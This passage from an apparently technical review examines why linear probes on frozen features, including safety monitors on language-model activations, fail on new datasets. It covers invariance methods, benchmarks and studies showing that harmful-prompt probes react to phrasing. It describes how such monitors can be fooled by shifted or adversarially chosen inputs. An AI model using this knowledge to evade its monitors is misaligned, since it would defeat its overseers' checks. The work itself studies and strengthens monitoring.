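| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, penalty at its limit | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The practical version depends on colour more than ERM does, and increasing λ makes this worse. The reason is that exact IRM requires the average label to be the same in all environments at each level of the output, whereas the practical penalty compares only one overall average per environment. With outputs a and b for the agreeing and conflicting cases, the penalty is zero when

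a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

One solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. Another is a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, which uses colour and has a lower training loss. Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a solution that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all. Adding more environments of the same kind therefore can't rule out the solution that uses colour, and Kamath and colleagues found that IRM still returns it as long as the added environments have β below 28 percent.

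All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers at a threshold of zero, because the sign of the output always follows the shape bit. But the reversal makes ERM and practical IRM's confidence less reliable, which matters for a monitor with a strict threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, both would catch 72 percent of positives in the first training environment and 9 percent after the reversal. Exact IRM would catch 90 percent in both, with a false positive rate of 10 percent.

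Sampling error from limited data can also make the method fail. Kamath and colleagues took an example with three environments where the practical version finds the invariant predictor, and changed the proportions by half a percentage point or less to imitate this error. Strictly enforcing the condition then left only the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

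### Making datasets look alike

Another approach is to give the features the same distribution in every domain, so that no classifier can use them to tell which domain an example came from. This makes errors unavoidable when the domains contain different shares of positives. Suppose half of the training texts are unsafe but only 1 percent of deployment traffic is. If the features have identical distributions in both, any classifier flags the same share of texts in both. Its error rate in each domain is at least the gap between the share it flags and the share that is unsafe, so its error rates in training and deployment must add up to at least 49 percentage points.

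Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that also covers partial alignment:

error in source + error in target ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

Each D is the distance between the two domains' distributions, measured from 0 to 1 as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The bound holds when D_labels is at least as large as D_features. It assumes that the input fully determines the label in each domain, but makes no assumption about the training algorithm. For the example above with perfect alignment, it gives 14 points, much less than the direct argument gives, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always tight. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws the practical conclusion that combining invariant features with a low source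 error is "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ.

Alignment can also fail when both domains have the same share of positive labels. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains. Shifting both ranges onto the interval from 0 to 1 aligns the inputs perfectly but places the positives of each domain on top of the negatives of the other. For any classifier that uses the shifted inputs, the source and target error rates sum to 100 percent.

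They also trained networks to recognize digits using an adversarial method, which adjusts the features until a second network can't identify the domain. Researchers have since tried this method on monitors. Across three datasets with different proportions of each digit, accuracy on the target domain rose quickly, within ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source domain kept improving.

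For monitors, the conflict is worst when each dataset contains only one class, because full alignment then also removes information about the label, as erasing dataset identity does. Aligning the features separately within each class avoids the conflict but requires both classes in every dataset. IRM doesn't require the features to have equal distributions, but it has a related weakness. The best offset b depends on the share of unsafe text, so datasets with different shares have different best classifiers even when the feature is perfectly stable. A developer can reweight each dataset to equal shares, but only if it contains both classes.

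### Perfect fit as an obstacle

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting the training data perfectly can make invariance unattainable. A probe with thousands of weights can easily reach such a fit. In their model, the label shifts the input along a stable direction and a shortcut direction, with equal noise in all dimensions. The strength of the shortcut, θ, ranges from −1 to 1. Training uses two environments with different values of θ, and the robust error is the worst error over all values of θ in that range.

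They prove that, for suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, any linear classifier that separates its training data with even a small margin has a robust error of at least 50 percent, with 99 percent probability. This holds for every training algorithm, including those with an invariance penalty. In the same setting, an algorithm that doesn't require a perfect fit can make the robust error as low as desired.

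The proof first shows that, in very high dimensions, the part of the weight vector outside the span of the training examples has almost no effect on predictions, so the classifier is effectively a weighted sum of those examples. It then shows that the sum must give substantial weight to the examples from the first environment to put them all on the correct side of the boundary by some margin, which also gives weight to the shortcut they contain. The ideal direction would also separate the training data, but no algorithm can distinguish it from the many other directions that do.

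Up to constant factors, the theorem's proof assumes at least as many dimensions as the square of the number of examples, or a million dimensions for 1,000 texts. It therefore does not directly cover an activation with 4,096 entries, but the experiments show the same effect with fewer dimensions. On simulated data with 900 training examples, IRM and four other methods improved on ERM in low dimensions, then lost their advantage once they fitted the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, a penalty for unequal error rates across backgrounds stopped working beyond about 1,000 features, which was also where the model began to fit the training data perfectly.

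The successful algorithm trains one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to fit only two weights, which combine the two classifiers under an invariance constraint. In the running example, the classifiers from the two datasets are (1, 2) and (1, 1), and twice the second minus the first is (1, 0), which uses only x₁. On Waterbirds, adding the penalty in this second stage reduced the gap in false negative rates by 20 percent on average, regardless of the number of features. In effect, the method compresses the features and then tests for invariance. Unlike principal component analysis, it uses the labels to compress them.

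The number of environments matters here too. Subtracting classifiers from one another can cancel the shortcuts only if their shortcut parts are linearly dependent. Having more environments than shortcut dimensions would guarantee this.

### When limiting information helps

An information bottleneck limits how much information a representation can carry about its input. Whether this helps depends on how much information the stable features contain about the label, according to *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021).

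When the stable features contain everything the input reveals about the label, invariance alone does not exclude shortcuts. Suppose a text is unsafe exactly when x₁ is positive. If a representation keeps both x₁ and the shortcut x₂, the best classifier in every environment is still the sign of x₁, so the representation passes IRM's test. A classifier trained on limited data may still give x₂ some weight, as a maximum-margin classifier does in the lemma of Kumar and colleagues. A limit on information favours dropping x₂, because this makes the representation smaller without reducing accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining a form of bottleneck with invariance fixes key failures of this kind.

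In the other case, the stable features leave some doubt about the label, and the shortcut adds information about it in the training data. A bottleneck used alone may then make matters worse. In the noisy two-feature example, a classifier limited to one feature would choose x₂, which is right 97.7 percent of the time in training, over x₁, which is right 84.1 percent of the time. Excluding the shortcut here requires using differences between environments, and the proof shows only that where invariance already succeeds, it still succeeds with the bottleneck added.

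Both guarantees also require limits on how much the new data can differ from the old, and no restriction on a probe's features removes that requirement. Ahuja and colleagues show that linear classification needs much stronger limits than linear regression, and that generalization to new environments is impossible without them.

Restricting a monitor's features is therefore useful when the activation contains a clean and complete sign of unsafe behaviour but the probe also picks up incidental features. If the sign is weak or noisy, a small probe may keep the incidental features and discard the sign, unless it has evidence from several datasets about which features are stable.

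### What seventeen datasets can rule out

None of these theorems is about activation monitors, so applying the count to monitors is an inference. Suppose a developer has 17 training datasets and treats each as an environment. A 4,096-entry activation could contain thousands of shortcut dimensions, for format, length, topic, language and so on. If it contains 1,000, the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues allows a representation that meets IRM's condition while retaining 984 dimensions of shortcuts. The datasets can't rule out this representation, however much text each contains.

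Now suppose the developer compresses the activation to ten dimensions before looking for invariance. If one dimension holds the signal, at most nine can be shortcuts, so 17 environments, which can rule out as many as 16, are enough. Compression also prevents the perfect fit that Wald and colleagues warn about, because a probe with ten weights can't fit 1,000 noisy examples exactly.

The argument depends on compression preserving the signal and keeping it separate from the shortcuts. In the running example, the first principal component mixes x₁ with x₂, so the best weight on it changes whenever the strength of x₂ does, and the only invariant predictor is a constant. Having seventeen datasets, or even a thousand, doesn't help, because compression has already merged the two features.

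Seventeen datasets may also provide fewer than 17 environments. If one language model wrote several of them from similar instructions, their shortcuts may barely differ. A dataset with only one class isn't an environment in this sense, so the developer would have to combine it with another dataset, and the difference in format between the two would become another shortcut.

Most importantly, the count applies only to training that enforces invariance. An ordinary logistic regression fitted to ten dimensions of pooled data doesn't get the same guarantee, because it will use any shortcut that predicts the label on average across the 17 datasets. In the running example, a regression fitted to the two pooled datasets would still give x₂ a large positive weight.

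### A later verdict on invariance

In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), David Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, now accepts that the evidence for its superiority over ERM "was limited". He bases this judgement on results from Rosenfeld, Kamath and their colleagues, and on earlier benchmark work that produced the DomainBed test suite. He gives two reasons for IRM's disappointing record. A label supplies only a few bits of information per example, too little to determine which mechanism a classifier should learn. The IRM objective is also so hard to optimize that researchers had to rely on approximations such as IRMv1. Using a linear probe on a few dimensions makes the objective easier to optimize, but the training labels still only distinguish "safe" from "unsafe".

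Lopez-Paz still regards invariance as a better guide to truth than probability, but proposes looking for it in a language model's written answers. The model would answer a question from several perspectives, such as those of three medical specialists, then extract what the answers have in common, or abstain if they share nothing. Reading the reasoning in an answer can reveal a shortcut that would not be visible from a label alone, provided the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it would rely on the model's text, whereas an activation monitor is independent of it. Perspectives generated by one model also share any errors in its training data.

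How to choose the environments remains unsolved in either setting. Lopez-Paz calls the lack of a general recipe a central obstacle and suggests that a model might propose its own environments. The main objection the paper considers is that enough data would show every correlation under every condition, making explicit invariance methods unnecessary. Lopez-Paz replies that new environments keep appearing, so a deployed system will always encounter some unfamiliar ones.

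## Benchmark evidence from image and text classification

Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning that tests ideas like IRM. Researchers train a model on several domains and then test it on one not used in training. By 2020 they had published dozens of specialized algorithms, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so nobody could tell which ones worked.

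### DomainBed and the rule for choosing settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight specialized algorithms with ERM under identical conditions, using a test suite they built called DomainBed. The suite has seven image datasets, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photos from cameras at different locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the weight of IRM's penalty) and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

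They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains, in percent.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Labelled examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

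Averaged over the seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than a point under any rule. IRM beat ERM only under the last rule, which a developer can't follow because it requires labels from the unseen domain. That lead came from one dataset, the coloured digits, where IRM got 70.2 percent and ERM 58.5. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 70.7 percent and IRM 69.0. When the settings came from the training domains instead, IRM got 51.8 percent on the coloured digits and ERM 52.0.

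The choice of rule matters so much because validation data from the training domains contains the same shortcuts as the training data. A setting that makes the model ignore a shortcut lowers the validation score, so the developer rejects it. In the two-feature example, selecting by validation score always picks the full classifier (98.7 percent) over the stable feature alone (84.1 percent).

Testing on whole domains left out of training is better but can fail in the same way. Suppose the shortcut's mean is 2y in one training dataset and y in the other, as in the earlier example of invariance. A classifier trained on the first dataset gets 91.0 percent accuracy on the second, and one trained on the second gets 98.3 percent on the first. A classifier that uses only the stable feature gets 84.1 percent on both, so the developer would still keep the shortcut. Leaving out domains can expose a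 shortcut only if the shortcut fails in at least one of the training datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The same applies to feature restriction, because the developer has to choose the number of dimensions or the strength of a penalty. A developer who tries many numbers of dimensions and reports the one that does best on the new data has used the last rule in the table.

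Their ERM baseline also beat the best previously published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7 percent against 84.5. They suspect this is partly because of a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image). They describe augmentation as a form of feature removal, since a model trained on objects in random colours learns to ignore colour. Unlike compression, augmentation removes features that a person has judged irrelevant to the label.

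### Shifts taken from practice

Some of DomainBed's tasks are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label some cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, five of which are shown in the table. Group DRO gives extra weight to the domain with the largest loss. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for the wildlife photos, which are scored by macro F1, an average over species that accounts for both missed animals and false identifications.

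| Task and shift | ERM, familiar data | ERM, shifted data | IRM, shifted data | Group DRO, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile user | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

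IRM did worse than ERM on all eight other datasets where the experimenters tried it. The tuning rule can't be the main reason for this, because they chose settings on a separate set of shifted data, such as photos from a third group of cameras.

The toxic-comment dataset is the exception, but it has a different kind of shift. The worst-scoring group appears in the training data but is rare, so giving it more weight helps. Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain here to their implementation showing the model more examples from the rare group, which any method could do.

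WILDS also overstates how often new data reduces performance, because it was built only from datasets with large drops. The paper lists five other real applications where a shift in place, time or users made little difference.

### What has changed since

The DomainBed result has held up as a description of the older methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites it as the finding that turned the field toward stricter evaluation. Newer methods do somewhat better. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) compiles results for five datasets, on which ERM averages 64.2 percent with the standard network, ResNet-50. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of its training, reaches 66.9. But plain ERM reaches 72.2 percent if it starts from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions.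 Better pretraining adds eight points, about three times as much as SWAD does.

The information bottleneck, the method in this literature that most resembles compressing a probe, has produced mixed results. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a new test of it on two datasets. On Office-Home, which contains images of household objects in four visual styles, the bottleneck lowered average accuracy from 67.1 to 65.6 percent. On Terra Incognita, it raised accuracy from 49.0 to 50.3 percent, well below the 56.4 percent reported in the original publication.

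Adding information about the domain can work better than removing it. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained classifiers on frozen features from CLIP and from DINO, a family of networks pretrained on images without labels. One version also received a description of each domain, such as "a pencil sketch". This version beat ordinary pooled training on PACS in most configurations, though the improvement was marginal for the largest networks. With the best network, a linear classifier that received the descriptions averaged 98.6 percent accuracy.

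Scores that high leave little room for improvement, and they may not reflect generalization, because CLIP's training data may well have included sketches and cartoons. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within the standard benchmarks are poorly separated and no longer challenging for large pretrained models, possibly because of such contamination. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) had already criticized DomainBed's protocol for not addressing the use of pretrained weights. A language model may likewise have been trained on the public datasets that researchers use to test its monitors.

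### Retraining only the last layer

In most of these experiments, the whole network was trained. An activation monitor is simpler because only the probe is trained. Two papers from 2022 study this simpler kind of training in image and text classifiers by freezing a trained network and refitting its last layer, a linear classifier on the network's internal features.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained a network on the training domains with ERM and froze its features. They then fitted the last layer on labelled examples from all domains, including the test domain, whose labels would normally be unavailable, and scored it on other examples from the test domain. This classifier beat the state of the art by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a network with every layer trained on all the domains, although on a few domains it fell about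 5 points short. The frozen features therefore contained nearly everything needed for the new domain, but ordinary training had failed to find the right last-layer weights.

Their own method for finding better weights without cheating, called DARE, rescales the features separately for each domain. If domain *e* has feature mean μ_e and covariance Σ_e, the classifier uses

Σ_e^(−1/2) x

in place of *x*. This gives every feature direction the same variance in every domain. A constraint also requires the classifier to be undecided at each domain's mean, so that a shift of the whole domain has no effect on its verdict. The new domain's covariance is unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. No feature disappears, but directions that vary a lot within a domain lose influence.

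The next table shows the paper's results for each dataset, averaged over its test domains. "Reweighted ERM" is ordinary training with each domain counted equally, whatever its size.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

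With frozen features, IRM does as well as ERM or better on three of the four datasets. In DomainBed's comparison, which trained the whole network, IRM scored more than five points below ERM on DomainNet. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that methods like IRM either learn worse features or are hard to optimize in a deep network. Both problems disappear when the features are frozen, so DomainBed's results may understate how well IRM works for probes. But reweighted ERM does equally well, which suggests that IRM's gain comes from weighting the domains equally and that the invariance penalty adds little. DARE gains 3.2 points on Office-Home and at most 2.3 on the other datasets, far less than the cheating classifier gains.

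The theory behind DARE is also less strict than the earlier result about how many environments a developer needs. Its guarantee still requires at least as many domains as there are directions in which domain means vary. But if most of this variation lies along a few directions, the excess error with fewer domains shrinks in proportion to 1/√E, where E is the number of domains. In that case, seventeen datasets may help even when they can't rule out every shortcut.

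In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) refit a network's last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. One of their benchmarks was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds and the background matches the bird in 95 percent of training images. They drew ten balanced samples of held-out images, each with equal numbers from the four combinations of bird and background. They then fitted a logistic regression to each sample and averaged the weights.

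Each pair in the table gives average accuracy, with groups in the same proportions as in the training data, followed by accuracy on the worst group. The last column uses the earlier break-even formula to calculate the share of traffic that would have to come from ERM's worst group, on top of a normal mix, for retraining to raise overall accuracy.

| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | Retrained last layer | Break-even share |
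|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 98.1 / 74.9 | 94.2 / 92.9 | 18% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 95.3 / 46.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 9% |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs | Negation words | 82.8 / 65.9 | 82.1 / 74.7 | 7% |
| CivilComments, toxicity | Demographic terms | 92.1 / 55.6 | 87.2 / 70.1 | 25% |

These are upper limits, because the retrained classifier may do worst on a different group. The results are a good reason to accept a small loss on familiar data, and two of the four datasets are text. The results also match those of Group DRO, which requires training the whole network with group labels.

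Because the balanced sets were small relative to the number of features, Kirichenko and colleagues penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero and so drops the corresponding features. But which features are dropped depends on examples where the shortcut fails. Restricting features with principal components, or with the same penalty applied to the original training data, would lack that evidence.

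A further experiment confirms that the network had already learned the bird's features. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the network scored only 38.4 percent on its worst group, but it scored 94 percent when the experimenters replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. On a harder synthetic task, where each image had a perfectly predictive digit above a photo of a car or a truck, the network did not represent the vehicle well enough for retraining to recover it.

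Retraining a model against one shortcut may not help with other shifts. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, tends to classify objects by texture. Refitting its last layer only on images with scrambled textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21 to 34 percent. But accuracy fell from 76.0 to 65.1 percent on ordinary photos and by three points on corrupted photos, and it rose by less than a point on drawings and other renditions. When the refit used both ordinary and scrambled images, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on ordinary photos and rose by 3.4 points on renditions and 0.9 points on corrupted photos.

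### Whether the two accuracies rise together

A large body of evidence suggests that developers usually can't gain accuracy on new data by giving up accuracy on familiar data, which is the trade that feature restriction relies on. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points lay almost exactly on a rising line for many shifts between familiar and new data. For CIFAR-10, a common image benchmark, and a later reproduction of it, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variation. Changing the amount of regularization, training time or data moved models only along the line. On shifts that show this pattern, a restriction that lowers accuracy on familiar data will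 also lower it on new data.

In the two-feature example, if new data weakens both features by half, the three classifiers that scored 98.7, 96.3 and 84.1 percent fall to 86.8, 81.4 and 69.1 percent. Their order stays the same, and their rescaled accuracies lie exactly on a rising line. If only the shortcut reverses, the order reverses too. A rising line is therefore a sign that the shift made the task harder without making particular features misleading.

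Miller and colleagues found exceptions, most clearly in Camelyon17, the WILDS set of tumour images. Models with 95 percent accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50 to 95 percent on images from a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined the same images with a set-up very close to a probe. They froze ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, further training slightly improved accuracy on familiar hospitals but reduced it on the new one. To widen the range of models, they also trained groups of 24 linear classifiers, with a penalty when classifiers in a group relied on the same features. Across these classifiers, as accuracy on familiar hospitals increased, accuracy on the new hospital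 first rose, then fell. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

Teney and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have missed the inverse pattern. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends merged into a vertical band. Choosing models by accuracy on familiar data has a similar effect, because it discards the models that lost some of that accuracy. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse pattern and advised against reducing a model's capacity to improve generalization. Teney and colleagues reply that this advice holds only while accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data rise together. They say it is hard to estimate how often the two diverge in practice.

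Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise combined with many irrelevant features can also make the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data negative. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data. To fit a wrong label, the classifier has to put weight on irrelevant features, which does little harm until those features change. Probes that read 4,096 activation entries and are trained on labels from another language model meet both conditions, so restricting their features could help even if the training data contains no shortcut.

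Two papers from 2025 challenge these benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the tendency for accuracy on new data to rise with accuracy on familiar data is an artifact of test data in which no harmful shortcut changes. ERM performs best on such data because there is no change in a shortcut to be robust against, so its results can't show that robust methods are useless. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of test examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy do worse. They found coherent groups of this kind in widely used benchmarks, and sometimes the group made up more than half of the test set.

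A search for examples on which classifiers do worse as their accuracy on familiar data improves will almost certainly find some, so a small group of them is weak evidence. A group that makes up half of the test set is harder to dismiss. But if accuracy over the whole test set still rises with accuracy on familiar data, the gains on the remaining examples outweigh the losses on this group. The classifier that is best on familiar data is then still the best choice for a developer who cares about average accuracy. For a monitor, the examples where accuracy falls could matter more, for example if they include most of the real attacks.

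### When larger models rely more on shortcuts

Restricting a probe leaves it fewer weights to adjust, so it matters whether extra weights make a model rely more on shortcuts. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a model well beyond the size at which it fits its training data perfectly improved average error but could increase error on minority groups. The effect depended on how far the majority groups outnumbered the minority groups and how strong the shortcut's signal in the input was relative to its noise.

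Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorize few examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and the background is misleading in only 240, which a model that relies on the background has to memorize. If the bird's own features misclassified 10 percent of the images, a model that relied on them would have to memorize about 480, so training would favour the background. This preference doesn't arise in a small model, which can't memorize either set.

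Giving minority examples more weight, a common remedy, failed for the large models. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size worked, even though it left less data. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, such subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 89.1 percent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 85.6 percent on CelebA. A probe with 4,096 weights and 1,000 training texts is also large in this sense, because it can memorize its training data. Its developer could balance the data by discarding some of it or shrink the probe until it can no longer memorize.

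A smaller probe will still rely somewhat on shortcuts, because they are useful on familiar data. For regularized linear regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a shortcut and its loss on familiar test data. It also describes Sagawa and colleagues' finding as one about training that reweights minority groups, so the finding may not apply to probes trained without reweighting.

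### Invariance on toxic comments

Of these experiments, the closest to a safety monitor used IRM to detect toxic comments. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna et al. (2020) turned each comment from a set of online news sites into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a frozen pretrained language model. They then trained logistic regressions on the vectors, one with ERM and one with IRM.

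They chose the comments so that mentioning a particular demographic group predicted toxicity in training. The presence or absence of a mention matched the toxicity label in 80 percent of comments in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment. Half of the comments in each environment were toxic. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Group mentioned | Familiar data, ERM | Familiar data, IRM | Reversed link, ERM | Reversed link, IRM |
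|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM is the better choice for the first two groups if the link reverses in at least about 30 percent of traffic, according to the break-even formula. For the third group, the link would have to reverse in at least 54 percent of traffic, and for the fourth, IRM is worse in both settings. IRM's best accuracy on reversed data is 62.5 percent, but Adragna and colleagues estimate that a fully invariant classifier could reach about 80 percent. They also chose the hyperparameters partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do.

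A follow-up experiment suggests that IRM was relying on another shortcut, comment length. When the experimenters replaced Sentence-BERT with the sum of each comment's word vectors, IRM scored 62.3 percent on the reversed data. With the mean of the same vectors, it scored exactly 50 percent. The sum and the mean point in the same direction, but only the sum grows with the number of words. Length predicted toxicity equally well in all three environments because they came from one source. The shortcut would probably fail on a platform with a strict length limit.

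Many monitors average over tokens, which removes this cue, but the same thing could happen with any feature that the training datasets share by accident. Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) got better results in *Invariant Language Modeling* when they built the environments to differ in one known way. They further trained two small language models on clean Wikipedia articles and on pages full of HTML code, then tested them on clean text. An invariance-based method reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.71 to 4.43 for one model and from 3.93 to 3.66 for the other.

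### From image features to language model activations

The results on frozen features apply most directly to activation monitors, because a linear probe is a last layer trained on frozen features. They imply that a monitor can fail on new data even when the activations contain the signal. A developer can check this by repeating the cheating experiment, which means fitting a probe to labelled examples from the new dataset and scoring it on other examples from the same dataset. Removing features from a linear probe can help only if this probe does well, which would show that better weights exist. The developer can then test whether restricting the monitor's features produces them.

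The image results don't guarantee that this check will succeed. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the cheating classifier did not reliably do well on features from a network that had been pretrained but not trained on the task. Language model activations normally come from such a network, since developers don't train the model to detect deception before they attach a probe. Linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features are highly accurate, which suggests that broader pretraining can make up for the lack of task training, at least for everyday objects.

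Last-layer retraining needs examples in which the shortcut fails, such as harmless text in the format of an attack. When each dataset contains only harmful or only harmless text, there may be no such examples, and a developer would have to write them. A small number might be enough. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has 56 images, and the retraining sets were small enough to need a penalty on the weights.

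DARE's rescaling requires a good estimate of the features' covariance (how they vary together), which takes much more data in high dimensions. For the version that estimates the new domain's covariance from unlabelled data, the error bound assumes a number of examples proportional to the square of the number of features. Ignoring constants, this is about 17 million texts for 4,096 activation entries and 10,000 for 100 principal components. Compression may therefore help prepare features for another method, even where it doesn't remove any shortcut itself.

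The benchmarks also differ from monitoring in two ways. They score average or worst-group accuracy, whereas a monitor runs at a low false-alarm rate, where the earlier calculation put the break-even share much higher. Their test inputs, such as photos from a camera in a new forest, also aren't chosen to fool the classifier, whereas an attacker can look for the inputs a monitor handles worst. This makes worst-group accuracy more relevant than average accuracy, but the groups that matter may include some the developer hasn't thought of.

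## Tests that hold out whole datasets of harmful prompts

Several groups have tested monitors of harmful prompts directly, by training a probe on some datasets and scoring it on others. The probes do use incidental features, and these have proved hard to remove. Image benchmarks can't show whether safety monitors rely on such shortcuts, or whether removing them would help.

### Probes that react to phrasing

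Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each training set combined up to 500 harmful requests from one collection with up to 500 ordinary questions or instructions from another. The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and its input was the last token's activation at the last layer. It correctly classified more than 98 percent of unseen examples from the same two collections.

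They then trained the probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, paired with one of two harmful sets, and tested them on other datasets. Across the fourteen combinations of language model and harmful set, the probes flagged 0 to 31 percent of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43 percent of those in AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. They did better on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, correctly classifying 79 to 95 percent of it as harmless.

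Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned the usual phrasing of harmful requests. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84 to 100 percent on the in-distribution data, mostly above 95. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17 percent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, as in a question about killing a computer process.

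### How far the evidence reaches

The rewrites and the XSTest prompts leave little doubt that phrasing and vocabulary affect the probes, but it is less clear how much of the collapse on HarmBench and AdvBench these two factors explain.

The word-count result shows only that a shortcut was available in the training data. The rewriting experiment is more direct, but its scores suggest that many of the test prompts were near-copies of training prompts. One of the rewritten datasets, MaliciousInstruct, has 100 prompts. Rewriting only the fifth reserved for testing would give accuracies in steps of about 5 points, but the reported accuracies include 11, 17 and 22 percent. A probe trained on a prompt labelled "harmful" may well flag the same prompt with one or two words changed. The rephrasing experiment also lacks a control in which GPT-4o rephrases harmful requests in the same way. If the probes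 would classify those as harmless too, their success on the harmless requests means little.

The result for early layers is harder to dismiss. Probes after the first layer, where a language model has done little more than look up its tokens, scored 94 to 98 percent on familiar data but caught only 23 to 33 percent of AdvBench. Probes at the middle layer caught 32 to 46 percent and those at the last layer 34 to 43 percent, so the choice of the last layer doesn't explain the failure. The choice of classifier doesn't seem to matter much either, since logistic regression and a small neural network also misjudged most of the harmless rewrites on Gemma-3-4B.

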